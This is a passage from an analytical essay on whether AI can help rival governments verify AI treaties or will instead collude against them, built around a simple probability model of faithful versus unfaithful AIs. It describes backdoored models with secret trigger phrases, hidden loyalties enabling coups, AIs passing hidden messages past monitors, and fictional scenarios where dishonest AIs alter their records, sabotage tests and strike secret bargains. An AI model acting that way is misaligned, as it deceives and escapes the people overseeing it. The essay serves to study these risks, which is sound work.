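More inspections of this kind should follow. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*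 that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These inspections are voluntary, and companies can end them until a law or treaty prevents this.

### Whether rivals can trust the same model

Replacing METR's staff with an AI would remove the problem of inspectors who remember too much, but both sides would then have to trust the AI. Shulman considers this the central difficulty. He thinks it will be fairly easy to solve once the science of AI is mature and widely known, because each country could then train its own adviser and check the other's claims. He thinks it will be harder before then, when one country or company is well ahead.

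Suppose the country leading in AI offers a treaty and an AI to supervise it. The country that is behind has the most to lose from a dishonest supervisor but is the least able to examine one. It could ask for the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior. The leading country will be reluctant to hand these over, because its bargaining power comes from its lead in AI.

Even full access might not be enough. Shulman compares the problem to checking commercial software for *backdoors*, hidden features that let an outsider take control. If Windows had backdoors for American intelligence, Russia or China might find one by searching the code, but they couldn't be sure of finding them all. An AI's makers could similarly give it a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally until it encountered a particular phrase, and then to work for someone else. Ordinary tests wouldn't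 reveal this, since no tester would happen to type the phrase.

Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested letting both sides inspect all the training data and then retrain the model from scratch to check that the result is the same. Shulman thought this was too optimistic. People have slipped deliberate flaws into open-source software, so a complete record of how a model was made doesn't prove that it is safe. But the record would help, because someone who cheats has to keep more documents consistent and has more chances to make a mistake.

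He also suggests ways to make a hidden loyalty useless without finding it. Further training might weaken a model's response to any secret phrase, or several models could vote on each decision. Voting works only if the same people haven't corrupted most of the models. In one example, a contractor supplies AI to the American military and keeps a code word that makes the whole force obey the contractor. If governments see this as a threat to themselves, they have a reason to pay for better detection whether or not they want a treaty.

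A more political solution is to involve people whom each side already trusts. Shulman thinks American conservatives might believe an uncomfortable answer from Elon Musk's Grok that they would dismiss from a company they saw as hostile. If experts from rival camps trained separate models to predict accurately, and all the models gave the same answer, each camp could rely on its own model. Two governments could do this too, although their models might share mistakes if they learned from similar data. The country that was behind in AI would also have a weaker model, so the models might disagree simply because one was less capable.

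### Cross-examining a stronger model

Shulman suggests a partial remedy for the gap in ability. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a weaker model that B trusts might be able to question a stronger one that B doesn't.

1. A lets B's model question A's stronger model without handing over the weights.
2. The stronger model has to support each claim with steps or evidence that the weaker one can check.
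3. The two sides agree in advance on rules that make lying harder, such as filming every experiment and announcing what it will test beforehand.
4. B's model asks follow-up questions and looks for contradictions.
5. B accepts a claim only if it survives.

These tests are meant to expose false answers while letting honest ones pass, even when the liar is more capable than the judge. If each follow-up question had an independent 10% chance of exposing a lie, 30 questions would expose it 96% of the time. If the chance were 1%, they would expose it only 26% of the time. A much stronger model might predict the questions and prepare a consistent story, and then even thousands of questions could fail to expose the lie.

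The approach has some early experimental support. Shulman describes a study in which researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 write programs containing backdoors and tested procedures for catching them. The procedures helped but weren't perfect. Programs are also an unusually favourable case, because anyone can run them and see what happens. An inspector can similarly visit an address to check for undeclared chips, but nobody can check in the same way whether a party will still obey a treaty in ten years.

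The forecasters' fictional scenarios include one in which cross-examining AIs succeeds and one in which it fails. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an American company separates several copies of a dishonest AI and asks each the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but they contradict each other when the researchers press for details. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the American government has an honest model and a more capable dishonest one examine each other. The dishonest one has already altered its own records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious about its rival. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, though they still judge the dishonest model more likely than not to be misaligned. Together, the scenarios suggest that cross-examination is more likely to work if the questioners control the records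 and the suspects can't prepare together.

*AI 2027* also shows what could go wrong between governments when every piece of evidence depends on a system that one side distrusts. American diplomats tell China that its leading AI is probably deceiving it, and offer to prove this if China shares the weights. China suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then supply tests that China can run itself. China has older models run the tests, and the AI passes, but the Americans point out that the AI may have sabotaged them, because it has been running security in China's data centres.

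Shulman claims only that cross-examination might settle some critical questions. It could help considerably with a treaty that depended on facts such as the number and location of chips, but much less with one that depended on an AI's loyalty. The judge would also have to be a faithful AI, because if B's own model were unfaithful, it could fail to flag a lie.

### One enforcer for two bargains

The treaty-enforcing AI in these scenarios, Consensus-1, would have to be loyal to the treaty, and building it would be a form of merging. *AI 2027* argues that once people know how to make a superintelligence follow its developer's rules, they can make one follow a treaty instead. Each country then replaces its AI chips with new ones that can run only this AI. They do this at the same pace so that neither gains an advantage by stopping halfway.

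A country that broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's at the same time. Once most of a country's chips were new, they would also search for hidden data centres there. This solves the commitment problem between the two countries because neither government would need to trust the other's intentions, though both would have to trust the enforcer.

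In all three versions of the story, AIs use the public treaty to enforce a bargain of their own.

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Two unfaithful AIs | A faithful American AI and an unfaithful Chinese one | A faithful American AI and two unfaithful ones |
| Public treaty | An end to the arms race | Peace between the United States and China | Limits on AI development |
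| AIs' bargain | Replace both AIs with one that serves their combined goals | Most of space for the American AI, the rest for the Chinese one | A quarter of space for the American AI, three quarters for the others |
| People who know | None | The White House | The top of the American government |
| Result | The AI kills humanity | A coup in China and an American-led world government | An American-led world government, with most of space lost to people |

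The race ending is the clearest case of collusion. Governments get the treaty they asked for, and international monitors correctly confirm that the old chips are gone. But the monitors can confirm only which program the new chips run, not what that program will eventually do, which is what the AIs bargained over. This is asymmetric verification, and better hardware inspection wouldn't fix it.

The slowdown ending is less clear-cut, because an American official could reasonably call its agreement a success for AI-assisted cooperation, while a Chinese official could reasonably call it a conspiracy. The American AI remains faithful and reports the whole discussion to the White House, but the Chinese AI tells its government only about the public treaty. The agreement prevents a war and gives both countries most of what they want at first, but it also allows the two AIs to arrange the overthrow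 of China's government. A government can therefore be betrayed by its own AI even when the other side's AI is faithful.

The 2026 scenario illustrates the serious economic damage that the alternative to Consensus-1 might do. The countries begin with measures that inspectors can check by eye. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so nobody can use them to train a new model, and try to keep undeclared chips below 5% of the total. Within months, tamper-resistant devices let inspectors confirm that no training is taking place, and data centres start to reopen. Consensus-1 takes over by the end of the year, once factories have made enough of the new chips.

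Crude measures, such as cutting a cable, are expensive, but they leave little room for a hidden bargain because a severed cable has no goals. A device that blocks training runs above a certain size is nearly as safe if experts on both sides can understand its whole design. A general-purpose AI that interprets the treaty and decides how to respond to violations could do far more good, but also far more harm if its designers had hidden something in it. Governments that couldn't verify an AI's goals could therefore use only the simpler measures and accept the extra expense.

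The scenario's author tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. This is weak evidence that such an enforcer is inevitable, since the author took the idea from *AI 2027* and acknowledges that the problems may reflect a lack of imagination. The stories are most useful as a test for real proposals. Before accepting an enforcer designed by AIs, governments should be able to explain how they would notice if it was also enforcing something else.

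### Diplomacy in 2026

Real diplomacy has not come close to an agreement that would need such an enforcer. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, while China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

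The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such promise in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026). Even a written promise would be very hard to verify. An officer who approves an AI's target in two seconds is technically involved in the decision, so an inspector would have to know how much thought the officer gave it.

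In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks are the most promising part for verification, but much depends on who the checkers are and what they may see. METR's experience suggests that companies will readily share conclusions but put up more resistance to sharing evidence.

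OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more technical proposal in November. He suggested that AI developers adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. He proposed measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers usually report its logarithm, called *loss*, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76.

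In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing these figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in an essay that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, despite the competitive disadvantage. But the Rupture Brief points out that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

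Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It reflects only the first stage of training and misses *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

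A limit on loss could therefore stop the wrong model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the example of GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily cheat by changing their training to make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Developers who obeyed the limit might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AIs that act against people's intentions. He would also track the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

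The companies' figures also aren't comparable, because each tests its models on its own private code. Confidential inspection could solve this. An outside body could keep a secret collection of text, test every company's model on it, and announce only whether each model had crossed the limit. It would need to guard the text, since a company that trained on it would get a misleading result. This wouldn't answer Kaplan's other objections, but the same body could also run secret tests of finished models.

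### Verification or political will

Scher and colleagues think political will is what is missing. *AI 2027* makes a similar claim. In its slowdown ending, the United States and China discuss a deal in December 2027, after both have worked on the technology to enforce one, and "the main problem is not technical but political". They do nothing because neither wants to look weak. They also have a second reason, which is partly a problem of verification, because neither government believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty, whatever its own engineers think.

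The example of war between A and B helps to distinguish verification from political will as obstacles to agreement. Peace would save the $2 trillion that war would destroy. Verification determines whether the two sides can trust each other enough to share that gain, while political will depends largely on whether they think there is a gain at all. If A expected to win with certainty at a cost of only $0.1 trillion, it would demand at least $9.9 trillion. B could then hope for at most $0.1 trillion, and even a perfect inspector would make little difference. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions for a pause, but the American company's leaders tell the president that there is no reason to stop while they are winning.

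By this test, the main obstacle between governments in 2026 was a lack of will. The United States and China could have started by counting chips and sending inspectors, which require no breakthrough in AI. They announced a dialogue, an incident channel and some general principles, but no limits to verify. Distrust may have kept them from proposing limits, so better verification could have helped. However, it is hard to argue that they had a deal ready and lacked only a way to verify it.

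OpenAI and Anthropic were in a different position. Both said they wanted to slow down under some conditions, but they disagreed publicly about how to measure progress. Verification was a real obstacle for them, and work such as Dean and Larsen's addresses it directly. Their willingness to slow down was still in some doubt, because neither had yet accepted a limit that outsiders could enforce, and supporting a limit in principle costs a company much less than stopping a profitable model to comply with it.

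AI might also strengthen political will. Shulman argues that honest AI advisers could have prevented many of the mistakes of the COVID-19 pandemic by showing leaders how delay would hurt them and giving them an authority to cite when they made unpopular choices. An adviser that both parties in a country trusted could help leaders support a treaty in the same way. But it could also truthfully tell a leader that the country was likely to win a race, which would make a treaty less attractive. And a leader who doubted the adviser's loyalty would have good reason to ignore it, so AI can't create the will for a deal unless leaders trust it.

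Timing makes the two obstacles harder to overcome together. Shulman opposed an early voluntary pause partly because he expects much more support for controls once AI has shown spectacular abilities. He also thinks extra months would be most useful then, when AI is close to automating its own improvement. Scher and colleagues want states to act sooner, because chips may spread to more places and AI may start improving too quickly for inspectors to keep up. If both are right, governments will be most willing to sign a treaty when verifying it is hardest. They would then need AI's help to check compliance, when the available AIs might be capable enough to deceive them.

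## When one expectation should raise the other

Anyone who expects AIs to be very good at reaching agreements among themselves should also expect them to be a lot of help when people negotiate, but only if people have faithful AIs working for them. A small model with purely illustrative numbers shows how much depends on that condition.

Let *t* be the chance that AIs are faithful. Faithful AIs try to help the people they work for to reach and keep agreements, and unfaithful AIs try to collude against them. Suppose either attempt succeeds 60% of the time if AIs have high coordination ability and 20% of the time if they have low ability. With high ability, the chance of successful collusion is (1 − *t*) × 0.6 and the chance of successful AI-assisted cooperation is *t* × 0.6. With low ability, these chances are (1 − *t*) × 0.2 and *t* × 0.2.

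| Chance that AIs are faithful (*t*) | Collusion, low ability | Collusion, high ability | Cooperation, low ability | Cooperation, high ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 54% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 6% | 18% | 54% |

Going from low to high ability triples both chances at any value of *t*. Changing *t* raises one chance and lowers the other. A pessimist who puts *t* at 0.1 and an optimist who puts it at 0.9 can therefore agree that AIs will be excellent at making deals and still give opposite forecasts.

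The pessimist's pair of beliefs is therefore consistent, but it must rest on distrust of AI. Suppose a pessimist with *t* at 0.1 says that AIs will collude because they negotiate so well, and that AI mediators will fail because negotiation is too hard for them. This pessimist assumes high ability when forecasting collusion and low ability when forecasting mediation, and so puts collusion at 54% but successful mediation at 2% instead of 6%. The mistake is easy to miss because it is only four percentage points, although the correct figure is three times as large. An optimist makes the same mistake by putting collusion at 2% instead of 6%.

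### What a pair of estimates reveals

Most people are unsure about ability too. If someone thinks ability will be high with probability *a*, their two estimates add up to 0.2 + 0.4*a*, and cooperation's share of that total is *t*. For example, a person who puts collusion at 40% and cooperation at 10% is acting as if *a* were 75% and *t* were 20%. A person who puts collusion at 50% and cooperation at 1% has to be 98% sure that AIs will be unfaithful, which may be more distrust than they would admit if asked directly.

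Any two estimates that add up to between 20% and 60% fit some combination of *a* and *t*, so we can't tell from the numbers alone that someone is inconsistent. We have to look at their reasons, or at how they respond to new evidence.

Some evidence suggests that experts' opinions do divide over trust. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the statement about switching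 AIs off, while academics averaged 2.9.

This split resembles a disagreement about *t*. If trust shapes most of what people think about AI, then, as in the model, those who fear collusion will usually be the ones who doubt that AI can broker treaties. But none of the nine statements was about coordination or treaties, so Field's results don't show how many experts hold both beliefs. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and 87 of them reached the final third of the survey.

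The two clusters may also differ in how capable they expect AI to be. In the whole sample, 42% agreed that AI that does research better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. Someone who believes that should expect AI to have little ability either to mediate between people or to collude with other AIs. Opinions have probably changed since Field's survey.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) gives some reason to hope that evidence could narrow the gap. In the existential risk debates it analyses, forecasts made up 26% of the root disagreements, compared with 11% of all premises, and causal claims made up 40%, compared with 29%. Whether AIs will be faithful is partly a forecast and partly a causal claim about what training does to them, so evidence should bear on it.

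### When abler AIs are less faithful

The model treats ability and faithfulness as unrelated, and in current AIs they can vary separately. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of language models played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. The models had similar capabilities, but a group running on Claude kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, while cooperation in a group running on Gemini often fell below 60%.

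Future AIs could be different, with more capable systems less likely to be faithful because developers find their goals harder to control. Suppose the probability that AIs are faithful is 0.7 at low ability and 0.3 at high ability. Going from low to high ability then raises the chance of collusion from 6% to 42%, but the chance of cooperation only from 14% to 18%. A pessimist who believes this can become much more afraid and hardly more hopeful on hearing that AIs are more able, because their distrust of AIs grows with ability.

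### Whether the skills are general

The rule also assumes that the skills AIs use to agree with each other are the ones people need help with. Researchers in *cooperative AI*, a field that tries to make AIs better at working with each other and with people, mostly think they are, which worries them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020), which set out the field's agenda, warns that the same skills could help a group exploit outsiders or help one party coerce another. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a test meant to encourage more cooperative AI, concedes that it is unclear how to give AIs these skills without also enabling them to collude against their human overseers.

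The table gives some examples.

| Skill | In an honest agreement | Against other people |
|---|---|---|
| Making binding commitments | A state proves that it will keep a treaty | A hacker proves that paying a ransom will get the files back |
| Understanding others | A mediator finds terms that both sides will accept | A blackmailer finds a victim's weak points |
| Punishing | Members of a treaty deter cheats | A cartel deters price cuts |
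| Hiding messages | Of little use | Plotters get past a monitor |

In *Back-fire Risks*, part of its course on the field, the Cooperative AI Foundation adds that an unfaithful AI would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. These researchers hope that AI will help people agree and fear that AIs will collude, and under the rule, anyone unsure about *t* should do both.

But hiding messages, the clearest exception in the table, helps AIs collude more than it helps people cooperate. Hammond and colleagues describe a test by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 passed a secret message to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the test measured ability, not willingness. Further progress of this kind would be a reason to expect more collusion but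 not more treaties.

Reading another AI's code and merging could have the same effect, particularly if only AIs can check each other's intentions. Suppose *t* is 0.5 and all the improvement comes from methods that only AIs can use. The chance of collusion then rises from 10% to 30%, while the chance of cooperation stays at 10%. If people let faithful AI delegates use these methods for a quarter of their agreements, the chance of cooperation rises to 15%.

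Some arguments for coordination among AIs depend much less on such methods than they seem to. One is that AIs will have similar aims because developers train them in similar ways. In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, the sceptic points out that this is even more true of people, who still often fail to agree. Another participant argues that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see the benefits of coordinating and find a way around the obstacles. Since this argument relies only on intelligence, it applies equally to faithful AIs trying to overcome obstacles to coordination between two governments.

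The rule depends on how AIs acting for themselves compare with people who have AIs to help them. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expects AIs to coordinate much more easily "than humans currently can". That may well be right, but comparing future AIs with people today can mislead, because people will have AI by then too.

People can also use courts to enforce their agreements, which AIs conspiring against their owners can't do. If all the improvement came from AI that drafted and monitored contracts for courts to enforce, the chance of cooperation would rise to 30% and the chance of collusion would stay at 10%. But Dafoe and colleagues point out that criminals have used cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on hidden websites to do business without courts, and AIs could probably do this too.

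Greater ability might also help either side less than the model assumes. Hammond and colleagues argue that general progress in AI may not solve the problem of private information. If high ability raised the chance of success only from 20% to 30%, both expectations would still rise together, but by half instead of tripling.

### Help from AIs that nobody trusts

In the model, an unfaithful AI is no help. In practice, people can use some of its work without trusting it, because they can check a draft treaty or a tip about undeclared chips. If a weaker, trusted AI cross-examined it, people might also be able to use some claims they couldn't check themselves.

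Suppose an unfaithful AI is 30% as useful for reaching agreements as a faithful one. For the pessimist with *t* at 0.1, the chance of cooperation with high ability rises from 6% to 22%, because 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 adds about 16 points. For the optimist, it rises only from 54% to 56%. Someone who expects almost nothing from AI-assisted cooperation must therefore believe both that AIs will be unfaithful and that people can't get useful work out of unfaithful AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares do believe the second claim about AIs clever enough to matter, but it needs a separate argument, and it is much more plausible when the task is judging whether a superintelligence is loyal than when the task is counting chips.

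People may also trust an AI that is secretly loyal to someone else. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, for example, military robots carry out a coup for the leaders of the AI project that built them. Solving technical alignment wouldn't prevent this, because the robots would be doing what their makers intended.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that AIs obey somebody, but in a third of those cases they secretly obey an insider at the company that made them. The chance that they are faithful to the governments using them is then 60%, and the chance of cooperation with high coordination ability is 36% instead of 54%. Coordination ability would also help the insider, whose AIs could work together across many ministries. Someone who is optimistic about alignment can therefore still have good reason to be pessimistic about treaties.

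### Which comes first

If ability grows over time, it matters how much of it each outcome needs. Suppose AI can help broker a major treaty at ability level 2, and AIs can collude successfully against everyone at level 5. Suppose also that governments need two years to adopt the tools and sign the treaty. The table compares two speeds of progress.

| | Ability grows one level a year | Ability grows two levels a year |
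|---|---|---|
| AI can help broker a treaty | Year 2 | Year 1 |
| Governments are ready to sign | Year 4 | Year 3 |
| AIs can collude against everyone | Year 5 | Year 2.5 |
| Time left for the treaty to prevent this | 1 year | None |

Faster AI progress brings both abilities sooner but leaves governments less time between them. Someone who learns that AI is improving twice as fast as expected could therefore reasonably become more afraid of collusion and less hopeful about treaties, even if they trust AI as much as before.

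Collusion could also come first, since two shops can fix a price in a few messages, while a treaty may need the consent of several parliaments. But collusion against everyone would require far more than a price cartel does, and the plotters would have to hide it. Small-scale versions of both already exist, in vending machine cartels and in AI mediators that help with the sale of a web domain, so we can infer little from them about which large-scale version will come first.

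*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay in Drexler's newsletter, argues that pessimists assume superintelligent AI could do almost anything, yet overlook that it could help rivals build defences strong enough to make attacking each other pointless. The newsletter proposes using AI to deploy such defences on a huge scale, with ways for each side to verify that the other's weapons are only defensive. The criticism is fair against anyone who thinks superintelligent AI would be unable to help in this way. It has less force against someone who thinks that the AI wouldn't faithfully do what it was asked, or that governments would have to agree before such AI existed.

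Slow adoption matters even without a deadline. If a treaty needs three governments and each has an independent 70% chance of accepting AI's help, there is a 34% chance that all three do. AIs wouldn't need anyone's approval to collude. Still, caution would partly protect governments, because an AI with no role in a ministry has fewer opportunities to betray it. The most exposed governments would be those that gave AI wide powers for other purposes, such as running their armed forces, but didn't trust it with diplomacy.

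### When one outcome changes the other

So far, the chance of cooperation has had no effect on the chance of collusion. But one purpose of a treaty might be to stop anyone from building AIs that could collude.

Suppose current AIs are faithful with probability 0.9, and the next generation will be highly able but faithful only with probability 0.5. If companies build the next generation, the chance of collusion is 30%. Suppose also that any treaty brokered by current AIs would prevent that collusion. If current AIs have low ability, they have an 18% chance of brokering a treaty, which reduces the overall chance of collusion to 25%. If they have high ability, they have a 54% chance, which reduces it to 14%. In this example, greater ability in current AIs should make us expect less collusion later.

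Faithful AIs might also restrain unfaithful ones directly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that AIs that are good at cooperating would be better at restraining AIs that seek power. This helps only if the faithful AIs are strong enough and people can tell which AIs are faithful.

Collusion can spoil cooperation too. In the earlier example with the pessimist, 16 of the 22 points came from treaties that people reached with help from unfaithful AIs. If one in four of those treaties contained the kind of hidden bargain between AIs found in the treaties of the *AI 2027* scenarios, then 4 of the 22 points would come from treaties that looked successful but hid collusion.

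### What to learn from a price cartel

One observation can change someone's opinion of both ability and faithfulness. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AIs have high ability and, independently, a 50% chance that they are faithful. In the model, this person gives collusion and cooperation a 20% chance each. They then read that AI agents running vending machines have colluded to fix prices.

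Suppose this person thinks that high ability would double the chance that agents fix prices, and that unfaithfulness would also double it. For example, the chance might be 80% for agents with both traits, 40% for agents with only one, and 20% for agents with neither. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it made the news, so the chance of high ability rises to 67% and the chance of faithfulness falls to 33%.

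| | Before the news | After, if price-fixing is a sign of unfaithfulness | After, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability is high | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| AIs are faithful | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Collusion | 20% | 31% | 23% |
| AI-assisted cooperation | 20% | 16% | 23% |

The news improved the person's opinion of AI's ability, but the loss of trust outweighed that improvement, so they reasonably become less hopeful about cooperation.

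The last column assumes that faithful and unfaithful agents are equally likely to fix prices. This assumption fits the vending agents better, because their cartel served their owner. Under it, the news should raise both expectations slightly. The agents also broke many of their agreements, which is evidence against high ability, so even the increase to 67% is probably too large.

Other cases of price-fixing should change these estimates even less. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software in 2017. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28%. The software adjusted prices using competitors' prices and other data, which requires nothing like the ability to negotiate. Its users also made more money, so it wasn't betraying them. The case shows that collusion can do real damage without much coordination ability,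 but it is almost no evidence about whether AI could broker a treaty or would betray its users.

Researchers could make such evidence more useful by testing ability and faithfulness separately. They could measure ability by telling agents to keep a difficult agreement, though this would reveal little about the agents' goals. They could learn more about faithfulness by giving an agent a chance to betray its owner, with no instruction that favours doing so.

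### The optimist's pair

An optimist who expects AI to broker treaties but dismisses the risk of collusion among AIs is as consistent as the pessimist, though this view requires *t* to be high. The same changes to the model also test this view.

Coordination methods that only AIs can use weaken the optimist's case, because they help any unfaithful AIs more than they help people. Slow adoption is also a bigger problem for the optimist than for the pessimist, who expected little from AI-assisted cooperation. But the optimist's case hardly depends on help from untrusted AIs, and if treaties require less ability than collusion, AIs could help people make treaties before they are able to collude.

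A treaty may also depend on several AIs at once. Suppose five governments each use a different AI delegate, and each delegate has an independent 90% chance of being faithful. The chance that all five are faithful is only 59%. If a single unfaithful delegate can ruin the treaty, the chance of success with high ability falls from 54% to 35%. If the other four can expose or outvote one unfaithful delegate, it rises to 55%. Optimists therefore have a strong reason to design treaties that survive one bad delegate.

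Using different AIs also makes collusion slightly less likely. There is an 8% chance that at least two of the five are unfaithful and so could collude. If all five governments used the same model, there would be a 10% chance that every delegate was unfaithful. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that researchers had barely tested whether Drexler's ways of preventing collusion, such as limiting communication between AIs, would work. Later experiments have begun to test this, with mixed results.

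An optimist who worries less about collusion because an AI mediated a business deal is making the same mistake as a pessimist who loses hope because AIs fixed the price of bottled water. When an AI mediator helps people agree, this is evidence of its ability, but only weak evidence of its faithfulness. The mediators in these experiments had little to gain by cheating, so faithful and unfaithful ones would probably have behaved much the same. It makes more sense for the person in the earlier example to again raise both cooperation and collusion to 23%. If the agreement were equally strong evidence of ability and faithfulness, they would instead raise cooperation to 31% and lower collusion to 16%.

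Dafoe and colleagues defend a more general optimism. They propose that large, widely shared improvements in cooperative skills tend to do more good than harm, and they call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial".

1. Cooperation benefits the people who cooperate by definition, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that will often be smaller.
2. Improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard remain evenly matched. Improvements in cooperation add up.
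3. In both evolution and human history, larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller groups that exploited others.

All three reasons assume that the improvements are widely shared. If AIs learned to make firm deals and people didn't, it would be as if only one of the two chess players had trained. The historical argument also offers limited comfort, because large states often grew by conquering people who had no say. Dafoe and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they treat the hypothesis as a starting point and ask when it fails.

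The hypothesis also doesn't settle whether anyone should try to speed up progress in coordination ability. In the model, going from low to high ability adds 0.4*t* to the chance of cooperation and 0.4 × (1 − *t*) to the chance of collusion. If successful collusion would be *k* times as bad as successful cooperation would be good, the change is worth making only if *t* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 0.8 if collusion is four times as bad and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad. Even the optimist with *t* at 0.9 should hesitate if collusion could mean permanent loss of control over the world.

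Developing skills that mainly help honest agreements would make the choice easier. If a new tool adds as much to cooperation as before but only a quarter as much to collusion, and collusion is nine times as bad, *t* only has to be above 69%. Dafoe and colleagues suggest some candidates, including tamper-resistant hardware that proves what a sensor recorded, and contracts that bind several parties at once, which are less useful for threats than a commitment by one party alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports this approach but warns that it is hard to know in advance which tools will matter. It compares the problem to predicting the importance of seat belts before the first car accidents.
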